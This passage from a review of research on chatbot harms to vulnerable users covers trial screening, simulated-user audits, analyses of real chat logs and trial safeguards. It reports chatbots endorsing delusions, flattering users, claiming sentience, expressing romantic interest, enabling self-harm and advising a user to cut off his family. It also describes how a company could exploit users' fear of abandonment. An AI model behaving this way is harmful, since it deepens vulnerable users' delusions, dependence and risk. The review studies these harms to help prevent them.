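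Screening by self-report also misses many people. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 users of role-play companions and excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. Based on their questionnaire scores, 44% of the participants still fell into groups the researchers considered vulnerable, including 23 people who scored high for depression, loneliness and social anxiety together. A program formed these groups by putting people with similar scores together, so the 44% is not a count of people who were ill. Even so, researchers who believe they have excluded vulnerable people have probably enrolled some, and may have made no plans for them.

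### Therabot

The Therabot trial shows how researchers can include people with clinical symptoms. A team at Dartmouth College trained the therapy chatbot on conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that the team used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned these adults to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

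Therabot's 106 users improved more than people on the waiting list, and the difference was still there after eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures seem to compare users with their own earlier scores, in which case they include any improvement that would have happened without the app. Users spent about six hours on the app in total and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist.

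The Therabot trial excluded people currently being treated for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Staff still had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, which is about one user in seven if nobody needed help twice. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The good results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by people, and the researchers warn that without clinicians' oversight such systems can endanger users in a crisis. A follow-up study of people who also have problems with cannabis excludes those with current psychosis or a moderate to high suicide risk, according to the trial listing on TrialX.

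### When researchers expect the new version to be safer

Therabot's developers built it to help the people they enrolled. Enrolling ill people is easier to justify in a trial like that than in a trial of flattery, where researchers ask them to use a version they suspect could make them worse. The same reasoning applies to moving heavy users of a warm companion to a more formal one. That trial can still reveal who is sensitive to warmth, but it can't show how newcomers become attached, because its participants already have a warm companion.

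The expectation could be wrong. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports on a chatbot that did not help people around the time of a birth. A version can also be safer in one way and worse in another. A formal chatbot may be less likely to reinforce a delusion but may leave a suicidal user feeling dismissed.

Taking a chatbot away may carry risks too. Deng and colleagues had participants talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and then stop for a week. In a group of ten mildly distressed people, symptoms of depression fell during the first week and reportedly rose again during the second. This is weak evidence, because the trial had no comparison group and the published test statistic of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 the paper reports. Still, researchers who enrol lonely people should plan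 for what happens when access to the chatbot ends.

A sensible rule would therefore depend on the version of the AI as well as the person. Lonely or depressed people who can consent should usually be able to join trials of versions that researchers expect to be no worse than what they already use. Researchers should give them a version they suspect is worse only if they have a strong reason to think that studying less vulnerable people can't answer the question. People in an acute psychotic, manic or suicidal crisis should get only versions designed to help them, with clinicians on hand.

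### What screening reveals, and to whom

To apply any such rule, researchers have to collect information that could hurt people if it leaked. A list of participants who are lonely, suicidal or prone to delusions would interest employers, insurers and scammers. Nugent and colleagues discuss a similar worry about biological markers of suicide risk, which could affect hiring and insurance and might identify people at risk before any treatment exists.

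Some studies collect far more than questionnaire answers. *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* captured a screenshot every five seconds while participants were using their phones over 28 days. Someone who used her phone for four hours a day would have produced about 80,000 images. The team encrypted the images, but many must have shown messages from friends who had not joined the study.

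Companies may be able to identify vulnerable users from their conversations, without a questionnaire. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that language models could use people's written answers to estimate with high accuracy how much support they needed. The models missed information about suicidality unless people were asked about it directly. Months of intimate conversation with a chatbot could well reveal as much as a few written answers.

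Such inferences can also be wrong. Because psychosis and mania are rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Counting disturbing messages could be even more misleading. In Deng and colleagues' study, moderation software and human checkers flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthy group, compared with 6% to 11% in the three vulnerable groups.

Accurate findings about people's vulnerabilities can be more dangerous than mistaken ones. Kipnis calls a vulnerability "an avenue of attack", and notes that the word brings to mind people ready to exploit it. Suppose a trial finds that people who fear abandonment become especially attached to a warm chatbot. A company could use this finding to give them a less clingy version, or to have the chatbot tell them how much it would miss them just before their subscription runs out. It might even exploit them without meaning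 to. If software chooses each user's version to maximise return visits, it will tend to give the warmest version to the people who find it hardest to leave, even if nobody at the company has labelled them vulnerable.

Keeping the findings secret would not prevent this, because a large company can discover the same pattern in its own data. It would mainly hide the pattern from users, doctors and regulators. Individual profiles should stay private, though, since nobody outside the research team needs to know which participants fear abandonment. Researchers should ask only the questions they will use, store the answers separately from names, and delete the link between the two once they no longer need it to keep participants safe. They should not give any participant's scores to a company that supplies the chatbot.

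## What can be learned without exposing anyone?

Screening and enrolling vulnerable people puts their privacy, and sometimes their health, at risk, so researchers should first learn what they can without involving them. Studies that don't involve them are good at showing how a chatbot behaves, but much worse at showing how its behaviour affects a person.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model or script that plays a person talking to a chatbot. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots with scripted users in *The Psychogenic Machine*. A clinician on the team wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion and ends up proposing something dangerous. A language model scored the replies from 0 (challenged the delusion) to 2 (amplified it). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 and Gemini 2.5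 Flash averaged 1.34. The chatbots did worse when users hinted at their beliefs and plans than when they stated them.

Scripts make the scores easy to compare, because every chatbot gets the same lines. But a scripted user can't react to the replies, so he carries on with his plan in turn eleven even if the chatbot's reply in turn ten would have talked a real person out of it.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, replaced the script with a language model that improvises. Their system, SIM-VAIL, gives this model one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It also gives the model one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting approval for a risky action or coming to depend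 on the chatbot.

The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* contains the instructions for the model that plays the user. To simulate a user with psychosis who wants a belief confirmed, the model must act as someone who suspects he is being monitored. It must describe coincidences in a way that invites the chatbot to find them meaningful, without ever saying that it wants agreement. Simulated users must not ask for methods of self-harm or violence, so a chatbot can't pass the test just by refusing forbidden requests.

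Pairing each of the five vulnerabilities with each of the six aims gives 30 simulated users. Every user talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, which produced 810 conversations. Another language model then scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including self-harm, flattery, dependence and an overall measure of concerning behaviour.

Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour generally got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had also played the users and done the scoring, so the team tested Claude again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still well below GPT-5's. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier.

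To check the scoring, the team asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the program's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41, so the program was about as reliable as one more doctor, a modest standard because the doctors often disagreed. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who scored a third of the conversations gave ratings closer to the program's, but he had helped to design the test.

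The scores can't be used to estimate how often real users get dangerous replies, because the simulated users are instructed to look for ways to make the chatbot fail. They are more useful for comparing versions. Before a trial of a warm and a formal chatbot with real people, researchers could test both on the same 30 simulated users and drop any version that behaves dangerously.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved better with them. This differs from the subgroup effect that human trials search for. A vulnerable user may fare worse than others because the chatbot treats her worse or because the same treatment hurts her more, and SIM-VAIL can detect only the first cause.

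### Real cases and longer conversations

Simulated users are less arbitrary if researchers base them on real events. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on reported cases. In one, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman, fell severely while travelling to meet her, and later died. Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that the team turned 18 such cases, covering six conditions, into more than 2,000 simulated scenarios, and that a co-author checked a random sample for plausibility.

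These scenarios can show how a chatbot might respond to someone like the man in the report, but not whether a different reply would have kept him at home. The cases are also unusual, because newspapers rarely report on people who talked to a chatbot and came to no harm.

Real delusions often develop over hundreds or thousands of messages, far more than SIM-VAIL's ten turns. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious.

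The team then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. The models treated the earlier replies as their own. Human coders rated the new replies for risk and safety, each from 0 to 3. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.12 and 0.26 for risk, while GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged between 1.51 and 1.91. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok advised him to block their texts and change his number, even when it was given none of the earlier conversation.

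A longer conversation history made GPT-4o more dangerous, raising its risk score from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12, but made Claude and GPT-5.2 more protective. A short test would therefore have understated the differences between them. However, the study used only one conversation and, with few exceptions, one reply to each test message. Claude and GPT-5.2 also had to continue a conversation that might never have gone so far with them.

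### Conversations that people have already had

Some people who were harmed have given researchers their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". On a sample of 560, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

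Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in response to 10%.

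Logs also contain behaviour that few designers of a simulation would think of. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next. But the team selected people who showed signs of delusion, so we can't tell from the logs which chatbot behaviours are dangerous. If chatbots claim to be sentient just as often to people who are unaffected by it, the claims alone can't explain why these 19 came to harm.

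The order of the messages gives a clue about cause. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 390,447 messages from 19 people to model how far each delusional message raised the odds that later ones would be delusional too. The table shows how long a single message's influence lasted and how much the built-up influence of earlier messages typically multiplied the odds. The last column converts the published averages into multiples.

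| Direction of influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Typical multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect, but that effect faded quickly. Delusions persisted mostly because the chatbot tended to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. In an experiment that supports this, Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 simulated conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's score was 0.41 points lower on average than in the unaltered conversation. A company might therefore prevent some harm by making its chatbot better at recovering from a bad reply.

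The evidence that chatbots influenced users is weaker. A model that allowed for such influence fitted the logs much better than one that didn't, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that timing doesn't prove cause. One reason is that the program that labelled the messages missed a fifth of the users' delusional ones. When it missed one, the chatbot's enthusiastic reply still showed that the user was having delusional thoughts. The reply would then help to predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on her.

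### Replaying real conversations to newer chatbots

Old logs can also be used to test new chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. The team had a newer chatbot reply to each of the user's messages, scored the reply, and then returned to the original conversation. The table shows how often the replies contained each of four behaviours. Each column uses conversations the team picked because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour.

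| Chatbot | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |

The models were recent when the study appeared in August 2026, though companies have released stronger ones since. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and older than Opus 4.7, expressed romantic interest a third as often and discouraged self-harm slightly more. Companies therefore can't assume that an update is safer and should test each one. Running the whole test on a model cost between $34 and $228, far less than a human trial.

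When the team added 350 earlier messages, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Nicholls and colleagues, however, had found that GPT-5.2 did better with a longer history. The difference may come from the histories themselves, since Lee's conversation builds steadily towards an obvious crisis, while real users may talk at length about ordinary subjects, which makes the warning signs harder to notice.

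### Could a perfect reasoner be misled?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to show that even people who reason well could be flattered into a delusion.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that strangers are following him, when in fact nobody is. In each round of conversation he says either that he is being followed or that he isn't, and the chatbot responds with one of two facts, such as whether the same car was parked outside again. Each fact has a 60% chance of looking suspicious if he is being followed and a 40% chance if he isn't. A suspicious fact multiplies the odds that he is being followed by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The man updates his belief correctly, except that he assumes the chatbot chooses its facts impartially.

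A fully sycophantic chatbot instead supports whatever he has just said, inventing a fact if it has to. If he happens to voice his suspicion first, his belief in it rises to 60%. He is then more likely to voice it again, and the chatbot will support it again.

| Suspicious facts minus reassuring facts | Odds that he is being followed | His belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
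| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 12 | 130 | 99% |

With an impartial chatbot, most facts would be reassuring, and the chance of suspicious facts ever outnumbering reassuring ones by 12 would be (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, about half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The users were identical at the start, so which of them became convinced was due only to chance.

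Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the man voices his suspicion and the chatbot can choose between two true facts, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random. Warning the user also helps, because an ideal reasoner learns to discount a chatbot that always agrees. Chatbots that flatter only some of the time are still a danger to such a reasoner, because their flattery is harder to detect.

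Real people may benefit less from warnings, as the experiment with warning labels suggested. The model shows that flattery can produce a delusion without any illness or faulty reasoning, but not how often this happens. It also cannot identify vulnerable users, because it does not include loneliness, lost sleep or psychosis unless somebody adds them and guesses how they work.

### When a company changes a companion

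In a natural experiment, researchers observe the effects of a change that somebody else made. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies changed or shut down chatbots that people used as companions. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play, and its competitor Soulmate closed. For 19 of these events, the team compared posts in Reddit forums about the chatbot before and after. They used other forums, such as r/movies, to allow for unrelated changes in mood.

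Immediately after a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the margin of error for the second estimate included no change. Suicidal expression rose more when the company had removed something that sustained the relationship, such as romantic conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company did not offer users practical help, such as a way to save their conversations.

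These results describe forums as a whole rather than individual users. After a shutdown, distressed users have more reason to post and contented ones have less, so the average post can become gloomier even if nobody's mood has changed. Some companies also acted after a suicide or under pressure from regulators, and the news itself may have upset people. Most importantly, the study measures the effects of losing a companion, and people's distress at the loss doesn't show whether having one had been good or bad for them.

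Better data could make natural experiments much more convincing. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Researchers with access to its records, and consent to contact users, could compare users just under 18, who lost access to these chats, with users just over 18, who kept it. The two groups would otherwise be much alike. The comparison would cover only a short period, because the younger group would soon turn 18, and it would be less accurate if many users had lied about their age.

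### What still requires people

The evidence that simulated users resemble real ones is limited. In the SIM-VAIL study, 80% of the doctors' ratings described the simulated user's message as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But each rating covered a single exchange, so the ratings don't show whether simulated users behave as most patients would over time. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their simulated users as approximations that they did not calibrate to real patients. Nicholls and colleagues doubt whether a language model can portray someone who gradually gets worse over a long conversation.

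Tests that use real messages can still be unrealistic. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies in DelusionEval's conversations, but when Moore and colleagues tested it again on the same conversations, it endorsed delusions in 37% of its replies instead of 85%. Part of the gap arose because the team had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt would usually look better. But the replay also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other conversations. Chatbots may therefore behave worse with real users than they do in tests.

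Even in a more accurate simulation, the scores would depend on what researchers think is good for people. Au Yeung and colleagues give the best score to a reply that challenges a delusion, but Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. If a chatbot tells a man who believes he is being followed that nobody is following him, he may be reassured or he may switch to a chatbot that agrees with him, and the reply gets the same score in both cases.

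Attachment and loneliness are just as hard to judge from a transcript. Kirk and colleagues could not have learned from reading the steered chatbot's replies that attachment would peak at a moderate level of warmth, or that a month of use would have no detectable effect on average emotional health.

If a version tells simulated users with psychosis to cut off their families, researchers can reject it without a human trial. But they need a trial when two versions pass such tests and clinicians disagree about which is better for people. For example, one version might gently question an odd belief, while another leaves it alone and asks how the user has been sleeping. Only people who hold such beliefs can show which approach leads them to sleep more, see a doctor or become less certain. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke long delusional episodes in an experiment, but this trial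 wouldn't have to provoke them, because its designers would expect both versions to help.

That approach would not show how much damage the rejected version would have done. A company can usually decide what to release without knowing this, but a court or regulator judging a chatbot already on sale may need an estimate. A trial of the kind described earlier, which moves some existing users to a less flattering version, could provide one.

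## Which safeguards limit the harm a trial can do?

When a question can be answered only by studying people, researchers can still choose carefully whom they expose and to what, watch for harm during the trial, and look after participants afterwards.

### Before the first conversation

Screening keeps out the people a version of the AI seems most likely to hurt. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) screened 3,406 people for a two-week pilot and found 184 eligible. They rejected anyone who reported any thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave students a chatbot to use between group therapy sessions. The researchers asked the same question but admitted students who had had such thoughts on "several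 days". A person's answer can also change after screening, so researchers should repeat the question during the trial.

Researchers can also restrict what the chatbot talks about. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of a chatbot, two of them sycophantic. In tests where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the more sycophantic version was correct 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain limited all four versions to three subjects they considered harmless: social media moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics. A program checked each message for relevance, and the interface blocked discussion of anything else.

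The researchers wanted to keep the sycophantic versions from influencing participants' views in any way, but a limit on topics can't guarantee that. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, about equally often with every version. Some would probably have given a different rating the second time anyway, but the study had no group without a chatbot to show how many. The limit mainly reduces the possible harm, since a slightly different view of plastic bags is unlikely to hurt anybody. It also prevents the study from showing how the same flattery would affect someone who is thinking of stopping her medication. A relevance filter also needs an exception for emergencies, so that a participant who mentions suicide while discussing plastics gets help instead of a notice that she is off topic.

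Limiting how much participants can use a chatbot involves a similar trade-off. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial in which researchers switched on a therapy chatbot only for scheduled sessions. They did this to standardise the timing, but it would also stop participants from talking all night to a version that might be harmful. However, researchers could not then study how talking all night affects people.

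Paying participants for time spent with a chatbot can undermine a dose limit. Graupensperger and colleagues paid participants $50 a week for using the chatbot for at least an hour and $30 for at least half an hour. This is reasonable in a pilot that needs people to try the product, but someone who feels worse after every conversation loses money by stopping. When a trial tests a version that may be harmful, participants who cut a session short should still get full pay.

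A team can also increase exposure in stages. Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-narratives*, built an AI tool that helps people write about difficult experiences. They asked the first 130 users, aged 18 to 20, for hypothetical stories only. They used these users' comments to revise the tool before 254 others used it to describe their own experiences. A trial that varies an AI's warmth could similarly begin with twenty people for three days and enrol more only if they were all well. This would catch common harms that appear quickly, but not an attachment that takes weeks to form.

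The mildest exposure is to show people written conversations instead of letting them have their own. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. In one scenario, the chatbot lavishly praises a user who has stopped taking medication and feels spiritually awakened. The researchers had warned participants that some replies might be manipulative. Participants could skip any scenario, though none did, and a moderator was on the video call to help if they became upset.

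Studies in which people read chatbot replies to someone else can show what people notice, though not how attachments or delusions develop. In one such study, 31 of the 34 participants recognised manipulation when a chatbot began sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, but only 17 recognised it in excessive flattery. One participant called a chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming". Live trials that rely on participants to report harm could therefore miss some of it.

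### While the trial runs

Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers. Their four-week trial included nearly 38,000 conversations, and participants pressed the button only for technical faults.

The chatbot probably did nothing that most participants would want to report, since 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. But a button works best for sudden, obvious problems, such as an abusive reply. Someone who is growing attached to a warm chatbot may see nothing wrong, and pressing the button would end a conversation she had been looking forward to. The trial's weekly questionnaires detected growing attachment, but it apparently led nobody to press the button.

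Software that checks messages for danger can miss harm that develops gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people can deteriorate over days or weeks without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, for instance by using it compulsively, losing sleep or withdrawing from other people.

Such software also raises false alarms. Graupensperger and colleagues made theirs very sensitive, and 10 of their 125 participants triggered an alert. Clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, but those participants had mentioned things like a fear of death during panic attacks, not suicidal thoughts. At the same rate, a four-week trial of 2,000 people would produce about 320 alerts, or 11 a day. A few clinicians could handle that, though they might read less carefully after many false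 alarms.

Even sensitive crisis-detection software depends on what users write. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a test with simulated users, some of them severely depressed and suicidal. None disclosed suicidal thoughts in the 48 sessions, so the chatbot's crisis protocol never started. Detection works better when users do disclose their thoughts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. In every case of suicide risk that clinicians found, the user had received crisis resources, but three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury got no intervention. Most of the team worked for the company Slingshot AI, and the audit could not count users who did not disclose their thoughts.

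In Tulbure and colleagues' study, therapists could read any conversation that a student shared or flagged, and a mention of self-harm or abuse would alert them. Nobody flagged anything and no alert went off. But at least half of the 17 students who finished the study didn't share any conversations, so the therapists may have seen little of what students discussed with the chatbot. One student used the chatbot only in the evening and at night, when no therapist was available. The weekly group meetings may have protected students better, because a therapist who sees students every week can notice when one looks exhausted.

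*Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* argues that a "human in the loop" should count as a safety measure only if researchers specify who is responsible, what they can see, when they act and what they can change. In the trial of a warm and a formal chatbot, for example, the protocol could require a clinician to read every alert within two hours, day or night, and let that clinician move a participant to the formal version without asking the researchers. This is especially important if the researchers use steering, because participants can't make a steered chatbot less warm by asking.

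To catch slower harms, researchers can ask every participant each week about sleep, mood, time with friends and unusual beliefs. They should phone anyone whose score worsens rather than automatically remove them from the trial. If 6% to 8% of participants got clearly worse, as in the British trial of personal advice from AI, researchers would make 24 to 32 calls in an arm of 400, most of them probably to people the chatbot had not harmed.

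### When should researchers stop an arm?

Many drug trials have an independent safety committee, usually made up of clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. The committee sees the results for each arm while the trial is running and can recommend stopping an arm. The researchers normally don't see these results, so they can't treat the arms differently because of them. Such a committee is particularly valuable when a company tests its own chatbot and would lose money if an arm stopped. But a committee that meets every three months might not meet at all during a four-week trial. In a trial that short, members would need to review serious events within a day or so, using rules they had agreed on in advance.

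Those rules should take account of how little a trial can show about rare events. Suppose an arm of 400 people, the size of Kirk and colleagues' arms, finishes without a serious event, such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. If each participant's risk is r, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/400, or 0.75%, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 0.75%. If 100 million people used the same version, a risk of 0.75% would mean that 750,000 of them had serious events.

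The bound is higher in smaller studies. It is 16% for Tulbure and colleagues' study, which had no events among 17 people. Lowering it to 0.07%, OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania, would take about 4,300 people in one arm. The calculation assumes that researchers hear about every event. If they hear about only half, the bound for an arm of 400 doubles to 1.5%.

A simple stopping rule ends an arm once it reaches a set number of serious events. Some events would happen anyway, so the rule will sometimes stop a harmless version. For example, if 0.25% of participants would have a serious event during the trial whatever chatbot they used, an arm of 400 would have one such event on average. A harmful version that raised the rate to 1% would lead to an average of four.

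| Events that stop an arm | Chance of stopping a harmless arm | Chance of stopping at least one of five harmless arms | Chance of stopping a harmful arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 78% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 34% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% | 57% |

Stopping at the first event would catch almost every harmful version, but a trial with five arms would almost never finish with all five still running. Waiting for a third event would let a quarter of harmful versions run to the end. Stopping a harmless version also does damage, because it wastes what participants have contributed and may give that version a bad reputation.

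These percentages depend on the background rate, which nobody knows well. If it were 0.5% instead of 0.25%, the three-event rule would stop 32% of harmless arms instead of 8%. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people believed a chatbot had contributed to, but the accounts were self-selected, so they can't show how common such harm is.

A better rule would use the count to trigger a pause. After a second event, for example, the committee could suspend the arm for a day or two, compare it with the others and read the conversations. Two emergencies in the warm arm are less worrying if the formal arm has had two as well. But if the committee finds that a chatbot encouraged somebody to attempt suicide, that one event should be enough to stop the arm permanently.

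### After the last conversation

The end of a trial can be hard on participants who have become attached to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week, and at the end explained the aims of the research and provided resources on relationships with AI. This can help people understand what happened to them, but it doesn't replace a chatbot they have talked to every weekday for a month.

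The trial also suggests a way to find participants who need more help. Those who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot rated their sadness about the conversations ending at 65.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.9 for those who left at once. Researchers who offer this choice could phone the saddest participants a few days later.

Researchers could also end the trial gradually, by announcing the end date at the start and then reducing conversations from five a week to three and then one. The argument for this is mainly an analogy with medicines that patients come off slowly, and if the version being tested is harmful, a slow ending prolongs the exposure. Moving people to a more neutral version for the last weeks would avoid that, but some may feel they have lost a friend. Letting participants keep a copy of their conversations might soften the loss, though it would be a bad idea for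 someone whose conversations had fed a delusion.

Follow-up after a trial can show whether any harm lasts, but Kirk and colleagues report no measurements of their four-week group after the final day. Tulbure and colleagues did no follow-up, and recommend 6 to 12 months of it in future studies. Researchers should also contact people who quit. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 176 of the 1,996 people who started using the chatbot did not reach the final session. If even two of them left because of a breakdown, an arm that appeared to have no serious events might have had one or two.

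A list of phone numbers may not be enough help for someone who is unwell at a check-in. A lonely person who has just lost her chatbot may not call a stranger, and a local clinic may have a waiting list of months. Researchers who give people a chatbot version they suspect of causing harm should arrange in advance for a clinician to see anyone who gets worse, and pay for it from the trial's budget. They should offer this care without requiring proof that the chatbot was to blame, because such proof would be almost impossible to provide for one person.

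### How often do trials report harm?

Most chatbot trials publish too little for anyone to judge whether their safeguards worked. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots. Only two reported formal monitoring of adverse events (anything bad that happens to participants during a study, whatever the cause), and none defined what would count as one. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, examined 37 studies of self-guided apps and websites for young people. Twelve described how they had looked for adverse events, and only eight reported any results.

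Safeguards during the studies seem just as patchy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review of 132 studies, in which 18% of those involving clients had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and 16% screened the chatbot's replies for harmful content. Some teams may have taken precautions without describing them. But these studies tested products meant to help people, and a trial of a version suspected of causing harm needs stricter safeguards.

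A report of "no adverse events" is hard to interpret unless it defines the term. Tulbure and colleagues write that the Therabot trial had none, perhaps because they counted only harm to patients. Olisaeloka and colleagues also count the chatbot's inappropriate replies, which staff corrected, as adverse events.

A useful trial report would state what counted as an adverse event, how researchers looked for it, how many people in each arm had one, and how many participants the team could not reach. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised data on harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers, and to publish their safety experiments whatever the outcome. Shared data would also help researchers estimate the risk of rare events. If ten trials each had an arm of 400 people using a similar version, defined serious events in the same way and found none, pooling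 them would lower the upper bound on the risk from 0.75% to 0.075%.

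## Who reviews these experiments, and what does the law require?

Who runs a trial mostly determines whether anyone outside the research team has to check its safeguards before it starts. The table shows how the requirements would differ if different organisations ran the same trial in the United States, using the month-long comparison of a warm and a formal chatbot as the example.

| Who runs the trial | Who has to approve it |
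|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant | An institutional review board (IRB), under federal rules |
| A university with private money | Usually an IRB, under the university's own policy |
| A company, with academics who only analyse anonymised data | Often nobody |
| A company improving its own chatbot | Usually nobody |
| A company developing a chatbot to treat depression | Often an IRB, under the rules for medical devices |

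The lonely woman who gets the warm chatbot runs the same risk in every row.

### The Common Rule

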